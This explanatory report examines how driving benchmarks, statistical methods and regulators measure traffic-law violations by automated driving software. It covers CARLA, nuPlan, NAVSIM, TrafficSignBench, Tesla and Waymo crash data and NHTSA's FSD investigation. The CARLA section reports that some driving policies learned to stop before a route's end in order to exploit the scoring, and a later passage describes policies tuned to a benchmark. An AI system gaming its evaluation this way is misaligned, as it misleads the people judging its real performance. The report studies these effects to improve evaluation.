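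NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, falls between the open-loop and closed-loop tests. The policy makes a single four-second plan, a simulated controller follows it, and the benchmark scores the resulting drive. *FPD-Drive* (2026), which presents a driving policy tested this way, explains that NAVSIM version 2 adds a second stage with artificially generated later scenes, in which the surrounding traffic responds to the car. But four seconds is too short for many stops, since a car braking from 30 mph at 3 m/s² needs 4.5 seconds to come to rest.

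### Scoring in CARLA and Bench2Drive

CARLA is an open simulator for urban driving, with a public leaderboard. The current rules are in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*. The driving score for a route is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty *P*:

*P* = 1 / (1 + the sum of all coefficients incurred)

Each infraction adds its coefficient to the sum every time it occurs. The older rules, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, multiplied the score by a factor below one for each infraction.

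| Infraction | Coefficient in 2.1 | Factor in 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Under version 2.1, a policy that breaks traffic law can outscore policies that don't. Suppose policy A completes a route but runs one stop sign. Its score is 100 / 1.25, or 80. Policy B obeys every sign but gets stuck three quarters of the way along, so it scores 75. Policy C also obeys every sign and finishes, but exceeds the four-minute limit in a scene where something blocks its way. That adds 0.4 to the sum, so its score is 100 / 1.4, or 71.

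Further violations cost less and less under the new formula:

| Stop signs run on a completed route | Score in 2.1 | Score in 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 67 | 64 |
| 4 | 50 | 41 |
| 10 | 29 | 11 |

Under version 2.1, a policy that hits one pedestrian and commits no other infraction scores 50, the same as one that runs four stop signs. CARLA lists the infractions in order of severity but doesn't explain how the coefficients were chosen. They reflect a judgement about how much each law matters. A rulebook could instead rank avoiding pedestrians above stopping at signs, so that no number of missed stop signs would count as much as hitting a pedestrian.

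CARLA's developers changed the formula because some entrants had learned to stop before the end of a route. They explain that, under the old rules, driving on could risk a bigger loss than standing still. Suppose a policy runs every stop sign it reaches on a route with ten evenly spaced signs. In version 2.0, it would score 16 if it parked after the fifth sign and 11 if it finished. In version 2.1, it would score 22 if it parked there and 29 if it finished. Parking can still score higher in version 2.1 when the violations come late. For example, a policy that would run four stop signs in the last 40 per cent of a route scores 60 if it parks before them and 50 if it finishes.

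The CARLA criteria don't give a speed threshold or minimum waiting time for "running a stop sign", so an evaluator has to look for these in the code. The example output on the same page shows a penalty of 0.8 for a drive with one red-light violation, but the new formula gives 0.71.

Speeding isn't on the list of infractions at all. A policy can, however, lose points for driving more slowly than nearby vehicles.

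Bench2Drive is a benchmark for end-to-end policies, based on CARLA. It uses CARLA's infraction detectors, so running a stop sign should count as an infraction there too. But Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrafficSignBench* that it mainly organises its results by driving ability, such as changing lanes or reacting when another car cuts in, rather than by traffic rule. *Safe2Drive* (2026) adds routes with roadworks and emergency vehicles and runs them through Bench2Drive's evaluator. Hitting a traffic cone or similar object in a work zone multiplies the score by 0.5, the same factor CARLA 2.0 used for hitting a pedestrian. The paper's stated reason is that such contact usually means the car has misread where it may drive.

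### Scoring in nuPlan and NAVSIM

In its closed-loop tests, nuPlan gives a policy zero for a scene if the car does any of the following:

- causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist
- leaves the drivable area
- drives more than six metres against oncoming traffic
- covers less than a fifth of the distance the human covered

Otherwise the score is mainly a weighted average of four measures: progress (weight 5), time to collision (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). It doesn't include whether the car obeys stop signs and red lights.

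The speed measure falls from 1 to 0 as the car's average excess over the speed limit during the scene rises from 0 to 2.23 m/s, or 5 mph. A car that drives 5 mph over the limit throughout loses 4 of 16 points and can still score 75 out of 100. The measure can't fall below 0, so a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone loses no more on this measure than a car doing 30.

A full stop can lower a nuPlan score, because the benchmark measures progress against that of the recorded human driver. Suppose the human rolled through a stop sign, and a policy that stops covers only 90 per cent of the human's distance. With full marks on everything else, the policy that stops scores 96.9, while one that rolls like the human scores 100.

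NAVSIM's first version checked for collisions the car caused and for leaving the drivable area, and averaged scores for progress, time to collision and comfort. Version 2 added two checks from traffic law. Crossing a stop line at a red light reduces the score to zero. Driving against the permitted direction halves the score after two metres and reduces it to zero after six. The Autoware Foundation lists the remaining measures and their weights as progress (5), time to collision (5), lane keeping (2) and two kinds of comfort (2 each). Version 2 has no check for stop signs or speed limits.

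Version 2 also waives some penalties. According to *PlanWAM* (2026), a policy gets full marks on any measure where the recorded human scored zero. This avoids penalizing a policy that has to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle, as the human did. But the waiver would undermine a stop-sign check. Most of the drivers Feest watched at clear crossings didn't stop fully. If NAVSIM's recordings showed similar driving, the waiver would excuse the policy at most of the signs where the law is the only reason to stop.

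The same offence therefore has very different consequences for an otherwise perfect drive:

| Violation | Points lost, CARLA 2.1 | Points lost, nuPlan | Points lost, NAVSIM v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running one stop sign | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Running one red light | 29 | 0 | 100, unless the human did too |
| Driving 5 mph over the limit throughout | 0 | 25 | 0 |

The points are for a whole route in CARLA but for a scene lasting seconds in nuPlan and NAVSIM, so the columns aren't on the same scale. The zeros are more informative because they mean a policy could roll through every stop sign in either of those two benchmarks without losing a point for it. An evaluator interested in stop signs should ask for the numbers of stop-sign violations and approaches rather than the overall score.

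### Searching for violations

A benchmark with fixed scenes can miss violations that happen only under unusual conditions. In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) used a program that changes the scene until the car breaks the law. They wrote Chinese traffic laws as STL formulas, with a further formula for each way of breaking a law. The program searches for scenes that raise the robustness of one of these violation formulas to zero or above, rather than scenes that push the robustness of the law itself below zero.

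The search has six steps:

1. Split each law into the different ways to break it. For a yellow light, these include failing to stop with enough room and hesitating at the line until the light turns red.
2. Generate 20 random scenes.
3. Run each scene in the simulator and calculate how close the car came to each violation.
4. If the car committed a violation, save the scene and cross that violation off the list. Otherwise, remember the scene that came closest.
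5. Create new scenes by combining and altering earlier ones, with a preference for those that came closest. The program can change the positions and speeds of other road users, the time of day and the weather.
6. Repeat from step 3 until no violations remain on the list or the program reaches its limit, which was 20 rounds in the tests.

Sun and colleagues tested versions 5.0 and 6.0 of Apollo, an automated driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator called LGSVL. Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws they tested, counting parts of the same article separately. Both a violation and an accident occurred in 173 of the generated scenes, 77 with version 5.0 and 96 with version 6.0. The researchers attributed the difference to a deep-learning model in version 6.0, which drove more aggressively than the hand-written program in 5.0. These versions date from 2019 and 2020, so the numbers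 don't describe current software.

Sun and colleagues identified 82 possible violations and compared their guided search with random scenes in six combinations of software and setting. The guided search found only 3 to 25 per cent more violations on average, and never more than 27 of the 82 in one run. Some of the remaining violations may be impossible in those settings.

Whether some of the 14 laws count as broken also depends on how Sun and colleagues wrote them as formulas. The Chinese regulations allow drivers to go on green, but the formula requires the car to move within two time steps, so a car that waits longer counts as breaking the law.

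In another case the formula is too lenient. At an intersection without lights, signs or markings, Article 52 requires drivers to stop and look before entering. The LawBreaker version requires the car to stand still *until* no vehicle with priority is ahead. Like the published formula for Britain's Rule 171, this lets the car drive straight through an empty intersection. Apollo had no violations of this rule, but that doesn't show that it stopped.

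The simulator also limits which rules the search can test. Sun and colleagues could test only 24 of the 60 Chinese rules they considered relevant, mostly because the maps lacked features such as railway tracks and arrow lights. Their specification language includes a variable for a stop sign ahead, but they could not test the rule on priority at intersections with signs.

Later work, such as *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, also automates drafting the formulas. Even with better search, someone still has to check each formula, because if it misstates the rule, the program will search for the wrong violations.

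### Benchmarks built around traffic rules

TrafficSignBench, by Smirnova and colleagues, covers 34 signs from the Russian traffic code and has 5,800 test scenes on street layouts from Moscow. It includes scenes in which obeying a sign makes the trip longer. In one group, the shortest way to the destination uses a road or turn that a sign forbids, but there is a longer lawful route. In another, a line of cars arrives on the main road just as the tested car reaches the intersection. A policy passes a scene only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination.

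| Policy | Standard driving score | Obeyed the sign and arrived |
|---|---|---|
| CaRL, trained by reinforcement learning | 39.6 | 2.9% |
| PlanT-2, trained by imitation | 28.6 | 5.9% |
| Car-following formula, best variant | 28.0 | 9.0% |
| PlanT-2 after further training on lawful drives | 74.2 | 72.3% |
| CaRL with coded rules for the signs | 80.9 | 80.0% |

Among the unmodified policies, the one with the best driving score had the worst result on signs. This supports Smirnova and colleagues' main claim that ordinary scores can hide unlawful driving. These policies had no explicit access to the traffic rules, so they had little information to act on when a sign closed the shortest route. Their low percentages therefore don't mean that they had learned the rules but didn't follow them.

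The last two rows are more useful for repairing a policy. Coded constraints, such as hard braking before a stop line, raised CaRL from 2.9 to 80.0 per cent without changing its network. Further training on lawful drives worked nearly as well for PlanT-2. To check that PlanT-2 had learned to use the signs, Smirnova and colleagues hid each sign's meaning but left the object in place. In 580 paired scenes, its success rate fell from 72.8 to 15.4 per cent.

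The retrained policy broke the sign's rule in 3.4 per cent of scenes. In another 24.7 per cent, it obeyed the rule but then crashed, left the road or otherwise failed to arrive. Its compliance was only about 81 per cent at crosswalks and roundabouts, where the car has to yield to others. Smirnova and colleagues give no separate result for stop signs.

Language models may also know a rule without recognising where it applies. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* reports that Qwen3-8B, a small language model, handled textbook-style questions from the driving-licence exam well. The researchers then gave it descriptions of 896 combinations of road features and asked what the law required and prohibited in each. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much wording it shared with an answer prepared by hand. The model scored 0.23 for required behaviour and 0.15 for prohibited behaviour. When the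 researchers first matched each combination to the applicable provisions, the scores rose to 0.73 and 0.77.

Shared wording is a rough measure, since a correct answer in different words loses points and a misplaced "not" lowers the score very little. On a measure of similar meaning, the improvement was smaller but still large.

*DriveCombo* (2026) tests models that handle both images and text on situations where several traffic rules apply at once. It turns written rules into 3D scenes and sorts the tasks into five levels of difficulty. This fills a gap left by TrafficSignBench, which mostly tests one sign at a time. But a model that correctly answers "stop, then yield to the cyclist" may still fail to stop the car before the line, so a reasoning score can't replace a closed-loop test.

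### From the simulator to the road

The reactive cars in nuPlan and the background cars in TrafficSignBench follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed mainly from its distance to the vehicle ahead. Smirnova and colleagues matched its settings to real traffic data, which makes car-following realistic, but the formula doesn't describe how people settle whose turn it is. A human driver at an all-way stop may hesitate when another car keeps rolling, or wave it through. Simulated drivers that don't do this can make a rolling stop look safer or more dangerous than it is.

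Many tests also leave out perception. Sun and colleagues gave Apollo the true positions of surrounding objects because its perception software was still under development, and the policies in TrafficSignBench receive signs as structured data. These tests can isolate a fault in the driving policy, but they won't reveal that a car misses faded signs. Entrants to CARLA must use simulated cameras and other sensors, so perception is included, but with computer graphics in place of real streets.

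The tests also don't cover all local rules. Smirnova and colleagues found equivalents for 84 to 100 per cent of their 34 signs in six other countries, but the United States wasn't one of them. They left out signs that apply only at certain times or to certain vehicles, such as a ban on turning during school hours, so a policy could pass every test and still turn illegally outside an American school.

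Developers can also tune a policy to a benchmark. Early stopping in CARLA was an obvious case, but ordinary training can have a similar effect. Smirnova and colleagues kept the training and test maps separate, so the retrained PlanT-2 could not simply memorise the streets, but it trained on the same 29 types of scene that appear in the test. Its 72.3 per cent result therefore shows that it can handle those situations on new streets. It could do much worse on a rule that the benchmark does not test.

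There is little evidence on whether simulated violations recur on real roads. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Smirnova and colleagues tested their scenes with a real car. Sun and colleagues repeated each problem at least three times, which rules out some one-off glitches, but they used the same simulator. They acknowledge that delays between the simulator and the driving software could cause some of the violations.

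*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* recorded violations by real cars in a field test but does not report running the same systems through the same scenes in simulation, so it is unknown how many of those violations a simulator would have predicted.

Comparing simulated with real driving would be fairly cheap for stop signs. An evaluator could choose 20 scenes in which the policy rolled through the stop in simulation and 20 in which it stopped, then rebuild all 40 on a test track. If the car rolled in 16 of the first group and 2 of the second, the simulator would be a good guide to where the software fails. If it rolled in 16 and 15, the simulation would have exposed a real fault but been almost useless for predicting when it occurs. An evaluator who tested only the scenes with simulated violations would see 16 rolling stops out of 20 in both cases and could not tell them apart.

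Outsiders can run such a comparison on Apollo because Baidu publishes its code. For a closed system such as FSD, they would need Tesla's help with the simulated half.

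## Comparing violation rates with those of human drivers

Before comparing software with people, an evaluator has to decide what to divide the violations by, such as miles driven or stop signs approached. Suppose a car rolls through one in every 1,000 stop signs it approaches. On city streets with four signs a mile, that is 4 violations per 1,000 miles. On country roads with one sign every five miles, it is 0.2. The car's rate per mile is 20 times higher in the city, even though it rolls through the same share of stop signs in both places.

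Each offence needs its own measure of exposure. For running red lights, it is the number of red lights the car meets. For speeding, it could be the distance driven with no slower car ahead, because a car stuck in a queue cannot speed.

The human drivers and the software must also face similar conditions. At stop signs, cross traffic matters most, since drivers stop far more often when another car is coming. If owners mostly use the software during rush hour and the human counts come from quiet mornings, the software will look more lawful than it is. The simplest remedy is to film both groups at the same signs during the same hours and apply the same speed threshold and stopping zone to both.

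### How many approaches a claim needs

If a car breaks the rule with probability *p* on each approach, and the approaches are independent, the chance of *n* clean approaches in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly *p* = 3 / *n*

After 300 approaches without a violation, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean approaches, or 7,500 miles on the city streets above and 150,000 miles on the country roads. A single violation in that test would raise the upper bound on the rate to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the evaluator would need about 47,000 approaches in total to bring it back to 1 in 10,000. If the detector catches only half of all violations, the bound doubles. Strictly, the count also starts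 again whenever an update changes the driving policy.

Showing that software stops more often than people at empty crossings takes relatively little data, because people so rarely stop there. If drivers roll through 85 per cent of the time and the software 50 per cent, about 25 approaches in each group are usually enough to detect the difference. Distinguishing a violation rate of 0.5 per cent from one of 1 per cent takes about 4,700 approaches in each group. A small test at a quiet stop sign could therefore show that software stops more often than human drivers even if it breaks the law half the time.

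### Repeated passes of the same signs

These calculations assume independent approaches, which repeated passes of the same sign are not. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of approaches by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of passes per sign, and *r* measures how alike the results at one sign are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the 300 clean approaches were ten passes of each of 30 signs, and *r* were 0.5, the design effect would be 5.5. The 300 approaches would then carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent.

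Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence the company assembled to win an exemption from European rules for FSD, describes drives on fixed routes in six European cities. Between June and November 2025, Tesla-trained safety drivers took FSD around each route between 32 and 184 times, covering about 23,000 km (14,000 miles) in total. Tesla counted each encounter with a listed road feature as a test, which FSD failed if the driver intervened to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation.

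Tesla's summary gives an overall pass rate above 99 per cent. Of the 24 kinds of test, keeping out of bus lanes and stopping at stop signs had the lowest pass rates, at about 93 per cent each. Drivers intervened in 191 of the 2,707 stop-sign tests, or 7.1 per cent. The routes had roughly one stop sign every five miles, so drivers intervened at a stop sign about once every 75 miles. With four stop signs a mile, the same failure rate would mean an intervention every 3.5 miles.

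Tesla's 95 per cent interval for the stop-sign failure rate, 6.2 to 8.1 per cent, is calculated as if every test were independent. But the tests probably involved only about 20 physical signs. The daytime results come in sets that appear to match the routes. One set has 97 passes of a bridge and 582 stop-sign tests, which suggests six signs per run. Drivers intervened in 69 of those 582 tests, compared with 12 of 855 in another set, so the location clearly mattered. With 20 signs and a modest correlation (*r*) of 0.1 between tests at the same sign, the interval would widen to between about 3 and 11 per cent. Even the wider interval would apply only to similar signs in those cities, not to stop signs across Europe.

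The figure also measures interventions rather than violations. A test counted as a pass if the driver let the car roll slowly over an empty crossing, and a driver may have braked when the software was about to stop anyway. There is no equivalent figure for human drivers. Producing one would require an examiner with a second brake pedal to ride beside ordinary drivers on the same routes.

Johanna.be's Belgian road test measured an offence more directly, by counting the 30 km/h zones in which FSD sped. The number of zones driven is a sensible denominator because each zone is a chance to speed. To compare FSD with people, a tester would need the share of human drivers who speed in the same zones when the road ahead is clear. Readers of any road test also need to know the distance driven, the software version and who paid for the test. In its own tests, Tesla wanted approval and also trained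 the people who decided when to intervene.

### Tesla's collision figures

Tesla's best-known safety claims are about collisions, not traffic violations. In July 2025 its finance chief said that a car using FSD was ten times safer, and since November 2025 the company has claimed about seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. A major collision is roughly one that sets off an airbag or a similar single-use restraint.

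Tesla estimated the US average by dividing the miles driven by all US vehicles by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes where at least one car was towed. Many such crashes are too mild to set off an airbag, so the US average includes collisions that Tesla leaves out of its own count. Reuters had Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redo the earlier tenfold comparison using only airbag crashes for both Tesla and the US average, and the ratio fell to about three. The federal data already identified airbag crashes, so Tesla could have made the same comparison.

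Tesla's estimate of the US average for minor collisions is even less reliable. Tesla had no direct measurement, so it multiplied its figure for major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions among manually driven Teslas. Any error in the major-collision figure therefore carries over into the minor-collision estimate.

The vehicles being compared also differ in age. Reuters reported that the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8. Newer cars of most makes have automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings, which prevent crashes whether a person or software is driving. Vehicle age would matter much less in a study of stop-sign violations, because old cars can stop as easily as new ones.

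Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. In an explanation of its method that predates the investigation, it argues that the tow-away data match its major collisions better than the other federal sources. It concedes that its assumptions may raise or lower the US average, and it calls the comparison between Teslas on FSD and Teslas driven by hand "the most direct and statistically valid". In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman also preferred that comparison to the national one. Using what appear to be Tesla's highway figures, he calculated a ratio of 1.8.

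The European evidence allows a fuller comparison for North America, covering January to October 2025, between FSD and manually driven Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic braking. Arterials are main through roads, and urban collectors are the busier streets within towns.

| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD, major collisions per million miles | Manual, major collisions per million miles |
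|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Across all roads, the collision rate for manual driving is about 2.5 times the rate for FSD. Part of the difference arises because owners use FSD more on highways, where collisions are rarer. If manual drivers had driven the same mix of roads as FSD, with their collision rate on each type of road unchanged, they would have had about 0.39 collisions per million miles, or 2.0 times the FSD rate.

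That is still a large difference, and chance does not explain it. The remaining problem is that people choose which miles to hand over to FSD. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving, and describes the results as associations, not proof of cause. Suppose easy miles produce 0.2 collisions per million and hard miles produce 2, whether a person or FSD is driving. If 95 per cent of FSD miles are easy but only 80 per cent of manual miles are, the rates come out at 0.29 and 0.56. FSD would look almost twice as safe even though it prevented no crashes. Nobody outside Tesla can tell how close this example is to the real figures. Koopman concluded that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving.

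Tesla also counts a collision against FSD only if the software was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers into a dangerous situation and the driver takes control eight seconds before the crash, Tesla's method leaves that crash out of FSD's record.

Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal repeated these objections about airbags, vehicle age and the five-second window in a letter to NHTSA dated June 16, 2026 (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They added that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it to Tesla. The missing reports matter most in the comparison with the US average, because federal crash data do not depend on a car's transmitter. They should partly cancel out in a comparison between two groups of Teslas, since both groups would be missing some.

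The senators also pointed out that NHTSA does not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so its crash reports can't be used to calculate crashes per mile. They asked the agency to collect mileage, road type and operating conditions, and to make companies report traffic violations as well as crashes. The day before, Reuters had reported that Tesla gave the disputed statistics to Dutch and Swedish regulators, according to EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026).

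Ratios based on few collisions can also change quickly. EVWire noted that the improvement ratio Tesla reported for Europe fell from 5.2 after 65 million km to 4.1 after 102 million km. If the human baseline stayed the same, the ratio for the additional 37 million km was about 3.

### The driver's share of the record

Even a perfectly matched comparison would not show how well FSD drives by itself, because a person was supervising it. In February 2026 Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion FSD miles in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Software that would cause a major collision every 100,000 miles could produce nearly the same record if drivers prevented 98 per cent of them. Much better software with inattentive drivers could also produce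 that record, but the two would perform very differently with nobody at the wheel.

The combined record of driver and software is suitable for judging whether a supervised car endangers other people, but not whether the software is ready to drive alone. For rolling stops, the combined record is probably closer to the software's own, since drivers seldom intervene.

### Waymo's comparison

Waymo avoids this problem because it counts only miles with no human driver. Its cars had driven 271.3 million such miles by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

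| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo's researchers built the benchmark from police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Location matters because the human benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix but 6.71 in San Francisco. Quartz (2026) described the human drivers as travelling "identical routes", which overstates how closely the method matches their driving to Waymo's.

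The researchers also use the same unit for the fleet and for human drivers. Police data often list crashes, while a company's fleet data list its vehicles that crashed. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. If someone compared a fleet's 3.3 crashed vehicles with the national 1.9 crashes, a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would look about 1.8 times as dangerous. Tesla also avoids this mistake, since it calculates its US average from crashed vehicles.

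One adjustment favours Waymo. The researchers assumed that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raised the human injury benchmark to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. They made no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, where the reductions are at least as large.

The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, and Waymo's cities have little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz also noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results are therefore weak evidence about driving elsewhere. For the roads and conditions they cover, the evidence is much stronger than Tesla's, because peer-reviewed papers describe the method and other researchers can download the data and check the results.

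### Why crash rates do not measure lawfulness

Most violations don't end in a crash. On urban collectors, Teslas on FSD had one major collision per 2.6 million miles. At four stop signs a mile, that means more than 10 million stop-sign approaches per major collision. A car could roll through a large share of them without visibly changing its collision rate, especially if it rolled only when the crossing was empty.

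A car that obeys the law can still be hit by another driver, and Waymo counts collisions regardless of fault. Its airbag crashes at intersections were 95 per cent below the benchmark, but its rear-end airbag crashes were only 41 per cent below. Stopping fully at every sign might even add a few rear-end crashes. A lower crash rate is good evidence of safety, but to find out whether a car obeys stop signs, an evaluator has to count how often it stops fully at them.

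### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo compares its cars with all local drivers to measure the cars' effect on current road safety. The average for those drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose impaired drivers cover 5 per cent of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as sober ones. The average crash rate is then 1.45 times the sober rate, and software that crashes 20 per cent less often than average would still crash 16 per cent more often than a sober driver.

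Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict as a stricter test of collision avoidance. An evaluator can check whether this model driver would have avoided a crash in a particular dangerous situation. The model is harder to turn into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, built another demanding benchmark from insurance claims against people driving the latest cars. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with taxi and ride-hailing drivers, but says no public data cover both their crashes and their mileage.

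Comparing software with attentive drivers sets a stricter standard for crashes than comparing it with all drivers, but not necessarily for stop signs. People often roll through an empty crossing on purpose after looking both ways, so removing drunk and distracted drivers from the sample would probably leave the share of rolling stops about the same.

Another solution is to compare the software with a competent driver who also follows the rules, as Britain's draft principles do. Such a driver stops at essentially every stop sign, so the human violation rate is no longer a useful target. The evaluator has to set a limit directly, such as one violation in 10,000 approaches, and collect enough driving data to test whether the software meets it.

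To assess speeding, Tesla compared FSD with surrounding traffic. Its European evidence includes 708 randomly selected samples in which FSD was exceeding the speed limit the system had determined and another vehicle was nearby. After excluding slow traffic, Tesla found that FSD drove no faster than the median of the surrounding vehicles in 98 per cent of the remaining 680. It presents this as evidence that the software corrects for wrongly determined limits without speeding excessively. But FSD could also match the surrounding traffic when everyone is speeding, so a tester would have to check the posted signs to tell whether the software had the limit wrong. The samples also can't show how often FSD speeds, because they all began with the car above the limit the system had determined. Measuring that would require a random sample of all its driving.

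## How regulators investigate, seek a fix and check that it holds

An evaluator who shows that a car breaks traffic law can publish the result but can't make the company change its software. In the United States, NHTSA can require a change if it proves a safety defect. In October 2025 the agency opened an investigation (PE25012) into traffic violations by FSD. It covers every Tesla that has had the software, an estimated 2,882,566 cars.

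### The reports behind PE25012

"PE" stands for preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA examines whether a defect might exist. If the evidence is strong enough, the agency moves to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before NHTSA closes the case or pushes for a recall.

NHTSA started with 58 reports, according to its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Of these, 44 were complaints from the public, and the other 14 were media reports and crash reports that companies must file under a federal order. Fourteen of the 58 incidents were crashes, which injured 23 people and killed nobody.

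| What FSD allegedly did | Complaints | Company crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered on a red light, did not stop fully or stay stopped, or misread the light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered oncoming lanes, crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The rows overlap because some complaints alleged more than one of these failures. NHTSA said the two most common scenarios were driving into an intersection against a red light and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. In some of the red-light crashes, the car had apparently stopped completely before driving on. In those cases the software had probably detected a reason to stop, so the fault may lie in its decision to start moving again.

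Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the state's transportation authority and police, NHTSA concluded that the problem might be repeatable. Investigators can test a repeatable problem on site instead of relying on a driver's memory. Tesla has since acted to address the problem at that intersection, but NHTSA did not specify what the company changed.

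### When a violation becomes a defect

NHTSA has to show an unreasonable risk to safety, not just a broken traffic law, and with a Level 2 system the driver is supposed to correct the software. In PE25012, the agency therefore asks whether FSD's actions are unexpected enough to "forestall the driver's supervision". The duty to supervise offers little protection if the driver has no warning and no time to react.

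If a car waiting at a red light sets off by itself at 2 m/s², and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to notice and press the brake, the car travels 2.25 metres and reaches 3 m/s. It travels another 0.75 metres under hard braking at 6 m/s², stopping three metres from where it started. It has probably crossed the line, but it may still be short of the cross traffic. If the driver takes three seconds, the car travels 12 metres in total and stops well inside the intersection. An attentive driver can therefore prevent some crashes even when it is too late to prevent the violation.

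Rolling stops are a borderline case under this test, because the driver gets little notice but the car is slow enough to stop quickly. NHTSA did not list rolling stops among the violations it is investigating, but its definition of the alleged defect covers responses to "signs". The agency also said it might consider other violations if evidence of them emerged.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a December letter to Tesla, defines the alleged defect in two ways. The first is a possible traffic violation in response to a signal, sign or lane marking. The second is a failure to tell the driver accurately and in time what the software is about to do. Tesla could address the second with better warnings alone. A chime three seconds before the car runs a red light would help the driver intervene, but it would not correct the error that makes the software run the light.

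### What NHTSA asked Tesla to provide

By December NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 company crash reports and 4 media reports. It asked Tesla for every related complaint, field report, claim and lawsuit the company knew of, with the software version, map version and coordinates for each incident.

For incidents with a confirmed or alleged crash, NHTSA also wanted a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It would help an investigator to find the source of the failure:

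- What the software perceived, whether this was accurate, and whether it conflicted with the map
- What the software planned to do next
- What the car showed or told the driver about that plan
- When the driver steered, braked or accelerated

NHTSA also asked for Tesla's own view of whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash.

NHTSA requested monthly figures for miles driven with FSD on and off, which would let it calculate incidents per mile. The public reports don't allow this calculation. The agency did not ask how many red lights or stop signs the cars had approached, so it can't use the mileage figures to work out how often FSD fails when it reaches one.

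NHTSA also required Tesla to list every relevant software change, including any it expected to release within 120 days, and give the expected or actual reduction in failures. For each change, Tesla had to state whether it would file a recall and, if not, justify that decision. The recall question matters because Tesla can update cars overnight. Federal law requires a recall for a safety defect even after the maker has fixed it, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Waymo filed that recall, over collisions with chains and gates, months after it had updated all the cars.

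A company that doesn't answer fully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million. A single violation would reach the maximum after about 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years.

### The work of finding incidents

Tesla's original deadline was January 19, 2026. A week earlier it asked for more time, partly because it was also answering questions in two other NHTSA investigations. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla searched its files for key words that people might use to describe a traffic violation, but most of the results were unrelated. At about 300 a day, checking the remaining 8,313 records by hand would take 28 working days.

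The next stage is slower. Tesla expected to prepare detailed answers for about ten incidents a week, so 100 relevant incidents would take ten weeks.

A keyword search can also miss a report in which the driver wrote "it just went" without mentioning a light or a sign. More importantly, Tesla was searching only for incidents that somebody had reported or that its own processes had already picked up. A car that rolled through an empty intersection while its driver did nothing would probably leave no such record. To find those cases, Tesla would have to run a violation detector over its drive logs.

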